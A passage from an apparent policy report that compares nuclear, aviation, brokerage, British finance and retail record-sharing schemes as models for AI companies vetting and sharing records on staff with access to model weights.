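| Terrorism links | Government watchlists | Published sanctions lists |
| Debts | Credit files | Credit files, with consent and within state limits |
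| Suspicious transactions | Banks' confidential reports to the Treasury | No access |
| Foreign travel | Border records | What staff declare, and where they log in |
| Bankruptcies and lawsuits | Public records | Public records |
| Past vetting decisions | Government-wide databases | Clearance status, but only for staff it employs on classified work |
| Behaviour at work | Reports from supervisors and colleagues | The company's own logs, and reports from managers and colleagues |

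The company can get most of the records that reveal money trouble or a criminal conviction, but it lacks several that would help most against a foreign intelligence service. For example, border records would have shown Linwei Ding's five months in China, whereas Google had only its own logs and whatever he chose to disclose.

Commercial background-check firms sell continuous searches of court and other records, subject to consent rules that vary by state. An AI company could use these searches to fill the gaps between the SL5 draft's rescreenings, which are 13 or 18 months apart. The company would learn of an arrest within days or weeks if the local court published its records promptly, but might never learn of it otherwise.

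Most of the evidence on such services concerns crime and driving offences. Uber introduced continuous checks on its American drivers in 2018, and the following year it said in its first US safety report that the checks had led it to remove more than 40,000 drivers. So a private company can run these searches on a very large workforce and act on the results. But it is not clear from the number of removals how many were mistaken or how many crimes they prevented, and a driving ban is a much more direct sign that a driver is dangerous than debt is that an engineer is disloyal. There is little public evidence on whether private continuous checks catch people who steal secrets.

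## The shared access records of US nuclear power plants

Most US nuclear power plants belong to private companies. Unlike AI developers, these companies can search FBI files on the people they vet, because Congress requires them to collect fingerprints, and federal law makes them tell one another when they deny or revoke someone's access. A federal rule sets the checks, and the industry runs a shared database of the results.

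The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, published the rule in 1991 and ordered stricter checks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to its *Access Authorization Programs*. The current version is *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, in the Code of Federal Regulations at 10 CFR 73.56. *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2014), a guideline from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, explains how to apply the rule. The NRC endorsed an early version of the guideline in 2004. If an operator writes the guideline into its security plan, the NRC can enforce it like a federal rule.

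### Checks before unescorted access

Unescorted access is permission to move around a plant's protected and vital areas without an escort. The rule also covers people who may never enter the plant, such as anyone who could affect its safety or security remotely by computer. The equivalent at an AI company would be an engineer who can change permissions on the weights from home.

Before granting access, the operator must complete these checks:

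- Identity: it validates the applicant's Social Security number, compares any fingerprint results with the claimed identity, and confirms a foreign national's immigration status.
- Employment history: it asks about the past three years, including why the applicant left each job and whether the employer would rehire them. It contacts every employer from the latest year, and for the two years before that, the one where the applicant worked longest in each month.
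- Criminal history: it obtains the FBI record and evaluates all of it.
- Credit history: it reviews the full file for debts and signs of fraud, and tries to get similar information from abroad if the applicant has lived there.
- References: it asks people outside the applicant's family and household about their reliability.
- Psychological assessment: the applicant takes a standard test. A psychologist or psychiatrist then interviews anyone whose scores raise concern, and everyone applying for the most critical jobs.

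A separate rule adds drug and alcohol tests. A reviewing official at the operator then weighs all the findings. A contractor's own employer may do much of the checking, but only the operator can grant access. Applicants do not have to be US citizens, and no particular crime automatically disqualifies them, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Access Authorization*. The official cannot deny someone access because of an arrest that ended in acquittal.

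Former employers outside the industry can still say very little, because the duty to disclose more applies only to companies inside the scheme. If a former employer does not answer within three business days, the operator notes this and confirms the job through another source. Under the guideline, the operator can also accept a reply that follows the employer's own policy on giving information, as long as its contents support approval. A neutral reference from a software company could be enough.

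### Behavioural observation and arrest reports

Everyone with unescorted access must watch for worrying behaviour in colleagues and report it. They pass an exam on what to look for before they start and normally take refresher training every year. The Nuclear Energy Institute's examples include frequent unexplained absence and an unusual interest in security or operations outside a person's own work. Jack Teixeira's colleagues saw a similar interest when he read intelligence unrelated to his job.

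Supervisors also review each person once a year. A supervisor who has seen too little of someone to form an opinion must interview them, which would matter at an AI company where many staff work remotely.

Each report goes to the reviewing official, who must reassess the person's access. If the official has doubts, they must at least suspend access during the inquiry. Under the rule, the operator may not record this suspension, called an administrative withdrawal, as a refusal. If the inquiry clears the person, the operator must remove anything from their records that links them to the suspension. Removing these records might reassure people who, like Teixeira's colleagues, fear that security officials will overreact to a report, although a contractor could still lose several weeks' work.

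People must also promptly report their own arrests, charges and convictions, apart from minor matters such as speeding tickets. The official decides the same day whether they can keep their access. Hiding an arrest is itself a reason to remove their access.

The plant operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. For people in critical jobs, such as security managers, reactor operators and administrators of plant computer networks, it repeats them at least every three years and the psychological assessment every five. If a check is overdue, the operator must suspend the person's access until the check is done.

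Under the guideline, the official also compares the new FBI record with the arrests the person reported, so each recheck tests their honesty. But an unreported arrest soon after a recheck might go unnoticed for almost five years, because the rule does not require the continuous record searches that the government runs on its own cleared staff. The SL5 draft's interval of 13 or 18 months would shorten that period.

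The rule is stricter about whether people still need access. Every 31 days, a manager must reapprove the list of people who may enter each vital area. Under the EU Code, signatories are to review who can reach their model weights only every six months.

### What the industry database contains

The industry's database is the Personnel Access Data System, or PADS. The Nuclear Energy Institute uses a participation agreement to control who takes part, and a contractor runs the system. Areva's *Nuclear Measurement plays an important role in Nuclear Power Plant staffing* (2010) said that one of the French company's business units had run PADS for more than 20 years, and that all 104 US plants used it. Rennhack's *FFD...PAD* (2022), a post on a forum for nuclear workers, said that the unit later became part of Mirion Technologies.

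The 2014 guideline sets out the minimum that operators must share:

| Event | Information shared |
|---|---|
| Operator grants access | Employer; dates of access and of the main checks; who holds the records |
| Access ends | Date; whether it ended favourably or unfavourably; whether the operator holds more information |
| Operator refuses or revokes access | Date; which company holds more information |
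| Drug or alcohol violation leads to a five-year or permanent ban | Type of ban and its date |
| Applicant withdraws consent | Date; which company holds the withdrawal |
| Applicant leaves before the official has judged a worrying finding | A marker; which company holds the file |

The minimum entry shows that an operator refused someone access, but it gives the reason only for drug and alcohol bans. An operator that wants the reasons in other cases must ask the company that holds the file, which must provide them if it receives the applicant's signed release. A hacker who copied the database would therefore get few accusations, but would get Social Security numbers and home addresses. The people who manage the database must also pass trustworthiness checks.

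Operators and approved contractors can use the data for access decisions, and the NRC can inspect it. Police need a court order to see it. Operators also check every visitor against the database on each day of the visit. If one operator has refused someone, no other operator may admit that person, even under escort, until it has completed the full set of initial checks itself. It may then reach a different decision.

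Applicants must consent in writing to the checks and to the sharing of the results. They can refuse, but refusal is sufficient reason to deny them access, so someone who wants to keep working in nuclear power has little choice. Applicants can withdraw consent later, but other operators will see that they did. Under the guideline, an operator must share a refusal even if it forgot to obtain consent.

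### A contractor who moves between two operators

Suppose a contractor who maintains control systems at a plant called Lakeside leaves on good terms, then applies to work at Hillcrest, which belongs to another company. Hillcrest looks her up in the database and counts the days since her access at Lakeside ended. The table is based on the guideline and applies if nothing worrying has come to light since then.

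| Time since last access | What Hillcrest must do |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Obtain consent, her personal history and proof of identity; test for drugs and alcohol in some cases |
| 31 to 365 days | Do the same, with drug and alcohol tests unless another programme has kept testing her; check her employment since Lakeside, which it may finish after she starts |
| More than a year but less than three | Repeat the credit, FBI, reference and psychological checks; check her employment since Lakeside |
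| Three years or more | Start again, with a three-year employment history |

In all four cases, Hillcrest also makes sure she has completed the required training. If her employer keeps her in an approved programme of observation and testing between jobs, the count of days does not start. Hillcrest then needs little more than her consent and proof of identity. This saves work for an industry that brings in contractors at short notice.

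Under the second row of the table, if she returns after 200 days, Hillcrest can let her in before it has spoken to anyone she worked for in the meantime. It has five business days to finish that check, or ten if the delay is outside its control and it knows of nothing disqualifying. An AI company that copied this rule could give a new engineer access to the weights for two weeks before learning why their last job ended. It could avoid this weakness by withholding permission to copy weights until the check was complete.

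If Lakeside finds information after she leaves that casts doubt on her reliability, and she has access at Hillcrest, it must tell Hillcrest the same day. Apple says it uncovered much of Chang Liu's alleged conduct only after he had moved to OpenAI. A similar duty would have required Apple to immediately tell OpenAI what it found, rather than letting Apple choose between sending a letter and suing.

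If Lakeside had ended her access unfavourably, the number of days would not matter. Hillcrest would have to keep her out and vet her from the beginning, and she would have to disclose the decision on her application. Omitting it would be a further ground for refusal.

### How the nuclear rules would treat the engineer at Company A

Under rules like these, if Company A dismissed the engineer who copied weights to a rented server, its reviewing official would have to examine the facts behind the dismissal and decide whether the engineer was still trustworthy. The guideline requires the same review when someone resigns to avoid dismissal.

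If the official decided against the engineer, Company B would see an unfavourable ending in the database. It could then obtain the reasons from Company A, which presumably could not use a private settlement to escape its federal duty to provide them. Company A's lawyers would also worry less about a defamation claim, because the law would require the company to answer and the engineer would have consented in writing.

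But the result still depends on Company A's judgement. The official might decide that the engineer was foolish but honest and record a favourable ending. That might be fair, but it would also suit a company that wanted to avoid an appeal and keep its own security failure quiet. The nuclear rule limits this temptation by requiring people independent of the programme's managers to audit every two years whether it works properly. These auditors could sample favourable endings to see whether the files supported them.

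### Corrections and appeals

Applicants can review the information an operator collects about them and correct mistakes. If the operator refuses access, it must explain why, accept further evidence and offer an impartial review by its own management. The guideline requires a reviewer from outside the access department who is at least as senior as the person who made the decision. The applicant stays out of the plant during the review.

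On written request, the operator must also hand over the information behind its decision, but it may hide the names of its sources. This protects colleagues who report concerns, but it makes it harder for the person accused to show that an accusation came from someone with a grudge. Under the guideline, an operator cannot refuse access because of an anonymous allegation that it has not corroborated.

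A nuclear worker who is refused access has less protection than a contractor with a government clearance. The worker's case is reviewed by someone employed by the company that made the decision, while the contractor can ask for a hearing before a judge. The NRC does not routinely examine individual refusals, but a worker can complain to it if the operator did not offer a proper review.

The 2014 guideline added a further stage for people who lose access they already had. A panel of three hears the case, with one member from the operator, one representing the worker and one independent. The operator must accept the majority's decision unless doing so would break federal regulations. The panel cannot hear drug, alcohol or medical cases, or cases based on a conviction for a serious crime. The worker pays half the costs, which may be hard for someone who has just lost a job.

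If a review goes in the worker's favour, the operator must delete or correct anything the reviewers found inaccurate. An operator that discovers an error in shared data must also correct it for everyone. An operator must keep the file supporting a refusal for only five years, but the guideline required refusals to remain visible as far back as January 1997. A worker could therefore face a refusal whose reasons nobody can now produce. An AI industry database could avoid this by deleting each entry when its supporting file expires.

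### A dispute over access to the database

The NRC's rule requires each operator to share information with all the others, but the trade association, NEI, decides who can use PADS. NEI ended access for companies in the NextEra group, which includes the utility Florida Power & Light, and they sued. Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled against them because the agreement "unambiguously limits PADS participation to current NEI members", according to The News Service of Florida's *Judge Sides with Nuclear Group in FPL Dispute*.

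It is unclear how complete the database is now. Rennhack wrote in a 2022 forum post that neither NextEra nor Entergy, another large operator, used it. The post is weak evidence, and in 2020 the NRC was still telling applicants that every operator could reach a common database. A company outside PADS still has to share its findings and can do so by hand, as the guideline allows when the system fails, but that would be slower and easier to forget.

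A shared database for AI companies could run into the same trouble. Meta declined to sign the EU Code, and a developer might also leave an industry body over fees or policy. If the body could then cut off that developer's access to the database, the other companies would also lose easy access to the developer's records. A law requiring companies to share findings could guarantee each of them access to the database on equal terms, whether or not they belonged to the body that ran it.

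### Evidence that the scheme works

The documents that define the scheme are better evidence of its design than of its results. NRC inspections and the audits held every two years can establish whether an operator made the required calls and finished its rechecks on time, but not how many saboteurs the checks kept out. A lack of sabotage would not show that the checks work either, because plants also have armed guards, barriers and searches, and few people may ever attempt sabotage.

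Some of the scheme is also secret. According to the notice of the revised rule (Federal Register, 2009), details of the security measures ordered after 2001 were protected information. The Nuclear Energy Institute keeps further criteria for reviewing officials in a restricted supplement. This secrecy makes it harder for an infiltrator to prepare, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the criteria are sensible or whether operators apply them in the same way. The NRC allows operators to set stricter standards than its own, so a refusal at one plant may reflect that plant's policy more than the applicant's character.

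The clearest benefit is probably speed. Areva described PADS as a way to bring workers into plants more efficiently, and plants could not use shorter checks for recent leavers without shared dates. AI companies would probably save less time, because a researcher who changes employer every few years moves far less often than a contractor who travels from plant to plant. AI companies also compete for the same researchers, so they would have more reason to distrust one another's entries than nuclear plants do.

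### RAND's lessons for AI companies

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) compares seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that a successful regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, companies left more gaps in their security. The nuclear scheme has the NRC, a detailed rule, and both audits and inspections. A voluntary agreement between AI companies might have good requirements but no one able to punish a member that withheld a finding.

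Mitch and colleagues also recommend matching the requirements to the risk. A newer NRC regulation, *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*, sets lighter requirements for some new plants. These plants have to update FBI checks only every ten years, and the regulation does not list a psychological assessment. An AI company could likewise reserve the most intrusive checks for people who can copy weights. The SL5 draft would instead have everyone complete the long disclosure form.

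The RAND report sets out four ways to govern AI security:

| Approach | Who would have to comply | RAND's rating of the security achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that choose to sell to the government | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No one | Low |

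The first approach is closest to the nuclear scheme. It would need a new law, and RAND expected it to put the heaviest burden on industry. Inspectors could visit companies, and penalties could include suspending a company's operations. The ratings concern security as a whole, so they are only a rough guide to which approach would suit staff records.

Full participation probably matters more for sharing records than for most other security measures. If four of five leading developers encrypt their weights well, those four are better protected whatever the fifth does. But if only four share records, an engineer who loses access at one of them can apply to the fifth, which will see no record of it. The four would also get no warning when hiring an engineer the fifth had dismissed. A scheme limited to federal suppliers or willing members would leave both gaps.

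The fourth approach could still improve the checks themselves. One of the options Mitch and colleagues suggest under it is giving AI developers wider access to the government's personnel vetting programmes. But a company still wouldn't learn why an applicant left their last job unless the previous employer also had to report what it found.

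## Records that must follow airline pilots and stockbrokers

American employers must already share staff records in two trades where people change jobs often. An airline must report its pilots' training, discipline and departures to a federal database, and the next airline must read the entries before the pilot flies for it. A brokerage firm must tell a regulator why each broker left, and the regulator publishes part of that information. The next employer learns far more this way than it would from a neutral reference. But one airline overlooked a crucial line in a pilot's file, and many brokerage firms hire people with public records of misconduct.

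### Why airlines had to start sharing records

In December 1994, an American Eagle commuter plane crashed near Raleigh-Durham, North Carolina, killing fifteen people. A previous employer had forced the pilot to quit because he flew poorly, and American Eagle hired him four days later without knowing this, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *House Report 104-684* (1996). The committee also described a captain whom Aloha Island Air had rejected for misrepresenting his employment record. Scenic Air Tours hired him without checking his background, and he was later involved in an accident.

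The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, had recommended background checks three times between 1988 and 1993. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, agreed with the aim but thought the checks would cost more than they were worth. Airlines sympathised with the idea of sharing records but feared that pilots who disliked their evaluations would sue, much as Company A's lawyers would fear a lawsuit from the engineer.

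Congress passed the Pilot Records Improvement Act in October 1996, and its terms are in the U.S. Code's *Airman certificates* (2023). Before letting a new pilot fly, an airline had to get the person's records from the FAA, state driving authorities and every company that had employed them as a pilot in the past five years. Former employers had 30 days to send what they held on the pilot's training, discipline and departure, including comments by the senior pilots who had tested the pilot.

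The pilot had to consent in writing, could ask for a copy of the records, and could submit corrections before the airline made its final decision. The airline could use the records only to decide whether to hire the pilot.

### Protection for employers who report

The 1996 law also addressed employers' fear of lawsuits over the records. An airline may ask an applicant to sign a release along with the consent form. An applicant who signs cannot sue the old employer, the new one or their staff over the records, whether for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence. States may not penalise anyone for supplying the records. An airline can reject an applicant who refuses to sign, and the applicant cannot sue over the rejection.

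The protection has one exception, which is narrower than the House committee wanted. The committee's bill would have allowed a lawsuit whenever an airline knowingly supplied false information, so that a manager with a grudge could not ruin a good pilot's career. The law in force also requires that someone kept the false record in violation of a federal criminal statute, so a pilot who could prove a deliberate lie might still lose.

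A similar law for AI companies would remove most of Company A's legal reasons for staying silent, as the nuclear rules would. But such broad protection would also give employers less reason to be careful about what they report. The committee's version would suit AI better, because a false accusation of stealing weights could end a career in an industry with only a few leading employers.

### The Colgan Air crash and the 2010 law

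On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The captain had reacted wrongly to a warning that the plane was close to stalling. According to the FAA's *Pilot Records Database* (2021), he had failed official flight tests in 1991 and 2002 and a proficiency check at Colgan in 2007. He had also needed additional training three times as a first officer (co-pilot) there.

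The 1996 law did not require Colgan to obtain records of the two failed official tests. An airline had to ask the FAA which certificates a pilot held, but not how many attempts the pilot had taken to earn them. In 2005, after another crash, the NTSB had recommended closing this gap. It thought that a single failure should not count against a pilot with an otherwise good record, but that several might be significant.

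Colgan's own files were unreliable too. The examiner said the captain passed his repeat check in 2007 the day after he failed, but the company's electronic records dated the pass 12 days later. If Colgan had sent this file to another airline, that airline would have received the error too.

The NTSB blamed the crash on the crew's flying and on Colgan's procedures for approaches in icy weather. It did not list missing records among the causes, but Congress passed a law in 2010 requiring the FAA to build an electronic database of pilot records, including failed tests. In 1996, the House committee had rejected a government system, preferring to let airlines exchange files directly. In 2016, Congress gave the FAA until 30 April 2017 to finish the database, but the FAA missed the deadline.

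### What Atlas Air did not learn

The old system was therefore still in use when Atlas Air, a cargo airline, hired a first officer in July 2017. On 23 February 2019, he was flying a Boeing 767 towards Houston when he or the turbulence apparently knocked a switch that made the plane speed up and raise its nose. He probably mistook the acceleration for a steep climb, and he pushed the nose down until the plane dived into a bay, killing all three people on board.

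The NTSB's *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water* (2020) reports that he had trained or worked at six airlines before Atlas and had run into difficulty at four of them.

| Employer | What happened | What he told Atlas | What Atlas received |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommutAir, 2011 | Resigned before completing initial training | Nothing | Nothing; the job was more than five years old |
| Air Wisconsin, 2012 | Resigned before completing initial training | Nothing | Nothing; Atlas did not know to ask |
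| Trans States, 2014 | Failed an oral exam and a flight test, then passed both; later failed a check on a regular flight | That he had worked there and had to repeat part of a flight test | Records of the failed flight test and the later check |
| Mesa, 2015 to 2017 | Tried to become a captain and failed | That he had worked there | A file with nine entries stating that he was "returning to FO" |

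Under the 1996 law, an airline had to write to each former employer, so it depended on the applicant to list them all. The first officer explained the gaps in his history as college, a layoff and work as an estate agent. Atlas's personnel director later told investigators that "it's hard to catch someone who's deliberately trying to deceive you."

Atlas also failed to act on evidence it did have, in the Mesa file. "FO" stands for first officer, so the entries meant Mesa had returned the pilot to that rank two months before Atlas hired him. Neither the contractor that collected the file nor Atlas's personnel department understood this, and nobody asked him or Mesa about it. Atlas's director of training said he would have wanted to follow it up. After the crash, Atlas had someone from its flight operations team review each applicant's records.

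An AI company could easily make the same mistake. A recruiter might read "storage permissions changed, moved to evaluation team" as an ordinary transfer, but a security engineer would ask whether the person had lost access to the weights.

Atlas hired him on 3 July but did not get his records until 11 August, a day after he began training in the full simulator. The law allowed this because it required the records only before a pilot started flying for the airline. By the time the records arrived, Atlas had invested in him, and both of its interview panels had rated him "highly recommended".

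Instructors at the pilot's earlier airlines had seen the same weakness he showed in the crash. One at Mesa said that when something unexpected happened in the simulator, the pilot became extremely anxious and pushed buttons without thinking. Another said the pilot's flying was among the worst he had ever seen.

It is less clear that Atlas would have rejected him if it had known. NTSB members said a finished database could have prevented the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Safety Board Cites Cockpit Crew Failures in Atlas Air Fatal Crash* (2020). In its more cautious written findings, the NTSB listed the FAA's delay as a contributing factor but acknowledged that nobody knows how the missing information would have affected Atlas's decisions.

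Atlas's own examiner failed him on a flight test in September 2017 and doubted that he could recover enough to finish the course, but he passed four days later. The manager in charge of training attributed his difficulties to a hurricane that had interrupted the course, family problems, and nerves because an FAA inspector was watching. Each explanation was reasonable for a pilot with one bad test, but would have been much harder to believe about someone who had already struggled at four airlines. Providing that context is probably the main value of a record that follows people from job to job.

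### How the pilot database works

The FAA published its final rule on the pilot records database in June 2021 and phased the database in over three years. Airlines have had to rely on it fully only since 9 September 2024, fourteen years after Congress ordered it. The FAA expected it to cost about $67 million over the first ten years, after subtracting what airlines would save on paperwork.

Employers must report each pilot's training and test results, drug and alcohol violations, final disciplinary actions and departure, normally within 30 days. The FAA adds its own records of certificates, failed tests, accidents and violations. The law also required employers to enter all records they had created since 1 August 2010 and any earlier ones they still held on that date.

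The new employer can see the entries from every employer that reported, so it no longer depends on the applicant's memory or honesty. It must also compare the last five years of entries with the jobs the applicant lists. The Atlas first officer's record would have included both Air Wisconsin and CommutAir. But foreign airlines and the US armed forces do not have to report, so a pilot's history can still have gaps. An AI version limited to American companies would likewise leave out an engineer's time at a foreign laboratory.

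Pilots decide which employer can see their records and for how long. They can read the entries and report mistakes. The FAA then marks the entry as disputed, and the employer that wrote it must correct it within 10 days or settle the dispute under its own procedure. Nobody outside the company has to review the decision, so a pilot has less protection here than a nuclear worker who loses access.

The entries stay on file until the pilot dies or 99 years have passed since their birth. Under the 1996 law, employers could not send most records more than five years old. Lifelong records make a pattern like the first officer's visible, but a 60-year-old captain's file may also include a test failed at 23. An AI industry could keep findings of deliberate theft for longer than findings of carelessness, which are weaker evidence about someone ten years later.

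A pilot's employer must not report records about a safety event that it handled through an approved voluntary reporting programme. This encourages pilots to admit errors, since an admission will not follow them to the next job. AI companies also need staff to admit errors. An engineer who notices that they have copied weights to the wrong server should report it within minutes, but may hesitate if the report would go into a permanent file that every rival company can read.

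Business aviation companies and their association, the NBAA, complained about burdensome record-keeping and the inclusion of examiners' comments. The FAA partly gave way, letting companies that fly their own staff wait until a hiring airline asks before they upload most training records. They must still promptly report a dismissal or any discipline that stops someone from flying. A small AI company could have a similar arrangement, in which it immediately reports withdrawing someone's weight access and keeps the rest of the file until another company asks for it.

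There is little evidence yet on whether the database prevents accidents. It has been fully in use for only about two years, and airline crashes are so rare that detecting a change would take far longer.

### What firms report when a broker leaves

In securities, the record is also partly public. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokerage firms under government supervision, requires a firm to file Form U5 within 30 days of a broker leaving and to state why the job ended (FINRA, *Accessing Form U5 in FinPro*, 2025). The firm must also give the broker a copy within 30 days and may have to pay a fee if it files late (FINRA, *Form U5*).

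The firm first classifies the departure, for example as a voluntary resignation, a discharge or "permitted to resign", according to CertFuel's *Form U4 and Form U5 Disclosure Requirements*, a guide for exam candidates. The firm then answers separate questions about criminal charges, regulatory action, customer complaints, any internal review that was under way, and whether the broker left after allegations of misconduct. FINRA stresses that a firm that gives the reason for the departure must still answer the other questions.

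This separation would have helped Company B. Company A could truthfully have recorded that the engineer left by agreement, but it would still have had to disclose that the departure followed an inquiry into copied weights.

A firm must also correct the form if it learns something later, and keep updating its answers until any open matter is settled. Since 2009, it has also been able to amend the stated reason, under conditions described in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 09-23* (2009). FINRA's staff read the explanations. If one is vague or seems to describe something the firm should have disclosed, they write to the firm to ask for clarification or further disclosure, according to FINRA's *Terminations Internal Reviews Webinar* (2023). If Mesa's regulator had staff doing the same job, they might have asked what "returning to FO" meant.

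The system still depends on honest answers. Robert D. Mitchell's law firm page *False U5 Filings* describes the case of Vincent McCrudden. His firm discharged him, and a disciplinary panel found that he had persuaded it to report a voluntary departure. An appeal body raised his penalty to a $50,000 fine and a one-year suspension. In another case on the same page, FINRA fined and suspended a man who had falsely reported that a departing broker was not under internal review or investigation. Company A and the engineer made a similar agreement about what to say, and no AI regulator could punish either of them for it.

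Anyone can search BrokerCheck, FINRA's free online register, for a broker's past jobs and many of these disclosures. For years, FINRA waited 15 days before releasing new information from Form U5 so that the broker had time to add a comment, according to an official notice on Justia (2015). It proposed a shorter wait in 2015.

Publishing brokers' disciplinary histories makes sense because customers need to decide whom to trust with their savings. The public has no comparable choice about AI engineers, and publishing their histories would also show foreign intelligence services which engineers might have a grievance.

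### Defamation suits and expungement

No federal statute protects brokerage firms from lawsuits over Form U5 the way one protects airlines, so their protection depends on state law. In *Rosenberg v. MetLife* (2007), a firm had written on the form that an internal review found a broker to be a "possible accessory to money laundering violations". New York's highest court held that statements on the form are absolutely privileged, so the broker could not win a defamation claim even if the firm had lied. It reasoned that the form was the first step in a regulator's investigation. Many other states give firms only a qualified privilege, which a broker can defeat by proving malice.

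Brokers sometimes win these disputes, most of which go to arbitration. In *Baravati v. Josephthal, Lyon & Ross* (1994), a federal appeals court upheld an arbitration award of $60,000 in damages and another $120,000 in punitive damages to a broker whose former firm had defamed him on the form. Such awards give firms' lawyers good reason to choose the mildest wording that FINRA's staff will accept.

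A broker can also ask arbitrators to order expungement, the deletion of an entry from the register. The arbitrators can change a defamatory explanation of a dismissal. They can recommend deleting a customer's complaint if, for example, it was false or the broker was not involved, but a court must confirm the deletion.

Expungement can also remove accurate warnings. The customer has often settled by the time of the hearing and has no reason to attend, so the arbitrators may hear only the broker's account. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting Misconduct*, studied several thousand requests and found that brokers who had obtained an expungement were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. Some of the deleted complaints would therefore have helped a future employer. FINRA tightened its rules in 2023, and three specially trained arbitrators must now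 all agree before a customer's complaint is deleted.

An AI register would face the same risk if the accusing company had lost interest by the time the engineer contested the accusation. After settling with the engineer, Company A would gain nothing by sending witnesses to a hearing that mainly protected Company B. The register could require the company to submit its evidence with the entry, so that reviewers would have more than the engineer's account.

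### Brokers who are hired despite a record

Because BrokerCheck is public, researchers can measure what employers do with such information. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used it to follow about 1.2 million people registered as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015.

The study counted six of the register's 23 categories of disclosure as misconduct: customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award; final regulatory, civil and criminal cases against the adviser; and departures after allegations. It left out pending and dismissed complaints. A firm may settle a weak claim to save legal costs, so a few of the advisers counted had probably done nothing wrong.

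About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those had more than one incident. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, so the register was useful for predicting future behaviour.

Employers often acted on misconduct. Of the advisers with new misconduct, 48 percent left their firm within a year, compared with 19 percent of other advisers. The 48 percent figure may be a little high because the definition of misconduct includes some departures. But 44 percent of the advisers who left after misconduct joined another firm in the industry within a year, compared with 52 percent of those who left without misconduct. A public record of misconduct therefore reduced the chance of a quick return by only eight percentage points.

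The advisers' new jobs tended to pay less, by about 10 percent, and to be at firms with more misconduct among their existing staff. The economists suggested that some firms specialise in customers who are unlikely to check an adviser's history, while others attract careful customers by keeping a clean record. They found more misconduct in counties with many elderly and less educated residents.

A firm may also have legitimate reasons to hire someone with a record. In a typical year, about 0.6 percent of advisers had new misconduct, so at five times that rate, about 3 percent of advisers with a record would have a new incident. A firm that supervised them closely might reasonably accept that risk, particularly if they brought profitable clients.

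These incentives would be partly different at an AI company. When a broker cheats a customer, the customer bears much of the loss, but an AI company that hires a thief loses its own weights, so Company B has a stronger reason to take a bad record seriously. It would still not bear all the harm, because a stolen model could help criminals or a hostile state hurt people who have no connection with the company. Its managers might also persuade themselves that an old finding was minor if a leading researcher could put the company months ahead of its rivals.

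*When Harry Fired Sally* (2022), a later paper by the same three economists, reported that after misconduct, female advisers were 20 percent more likely than male advisers to lose their jobs and 30 percent less likely to find new ones. Written adjudication criteria would make such a bias easier to detect, because an auditor could compare decisions about people with similar findings, but they would not remove it.

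Some brokers also move to jobs the register doesn't cover. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, traced people who left FINRA's supervision and went on selling other financial products, such as insurance, under different regulators. Similarly, an engineer whom all the leading AI companies rejected could join a start-up, supplier or cloud provider that had access to model weights but took no part in those companies' scheme.

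Since 2022, FINRA has been able to require a firm with far more misconduct disclosures than its peers to set money aside in a restricted account. The nuclear rules go further by requiring full new vetting after a refusal. An AI scheme could take a middle course, letting Company B hire the engineer but requiring it to record its reasons and restrict the engineer's access at first.

### Regulatory references in British finance

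In Britain, employers exchange these records privately, and there is no central file of past misconduct. A financial firm filling a post in which someone could do serious harm must obtain a "regulatory reference" from every employer the candidate has had in the past six years. This rule has applied to banks and insurers since 2017 and to most other financial firms since 2019. A former employer that is itself a regulated firm must answer on a standard template, normally within six weeks. It must disclose whether it found that the person broke the regulator's conduct rules or was unfit for the job, along with the facts and any disciplinary action. The six-year limit does not apply to serious misconduct.

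A firm may not sign an agreement that limits what it can disclose in the reference, so Company A could not have promised the engineer that it would give only a title and dates. If a firm discovers something within six years of the person's departure that would have changed the reference, it must find out who employs them now and send a correction. In the invented case, this rule would matter if Company A recovered the missing server logs a year later and found that somebody had downloaded the weights.

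The private exchange avoids creating one large store of accusations for hackers to steal, and it lets the old employer explain the circumstances in more detail than a database entry usually allows. The firm should normally have given the person a chance to comment on an allegation before including it in the reference, but it does not have to show them the reference.

British employers have less legal protection than American airlines. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an employer who fails to take reasonable care in writing a reference can be liable to the former employee, even if the mistake was honest. The risk of being sued encourages firms to investigate properly before recording a finding, but also to stop investigating when the person resigns, because a firm that has reached no conclusion has less to disclose.

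Like the one Atlas used, this system can also miss a job that the applicant leaves out. The new firm writes to the employers it knows about, so it may not get a reference from the omitted employer unless a public register or an unexplained gap in the applicant's work history reveals the job.

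## Shared lists of accused workers in retail and construction

Airlines and brokerages share staff records because laws and regulators require it. American retailers and British construction companies started sharing lists of workers on their own initiative, with few rules about what could go into a file or how a worker could challenge it. The retailers wanted to keep out thieves, while the builders also kept out people who had organised unions or complained about safety. If AI companies set up a list without waiting for new legislation, it would start out much like these two.

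### How the Esteem database recorded theft

Employee theft accounted for about 44 percent of American retailers' missing merchandise in 2011, worth some $15 billion, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Retailers attempt to track theft in vast databases* (2013). Background-check firms ran databases of accused workers for tens of thousands of subscribers, including Target, CVS and Family Dollar. One database, Esteem, belonged to LexisNexis until First Advantage bought it in February 2013.

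In *Goode v. LexisNexis Risk & Information Analytics Group, Inc*, Judge Jan DuBois (2012) described how Esteem worked, taking the workers' allegations as true because he was deciding whether the lawsuit could go ahead. Member stores paid a fee and had to report thefts by their own staff and customers. A store could report an incident without a conviction if it had referred the case for prosecution or if the person had signed a statement admitting guilt.

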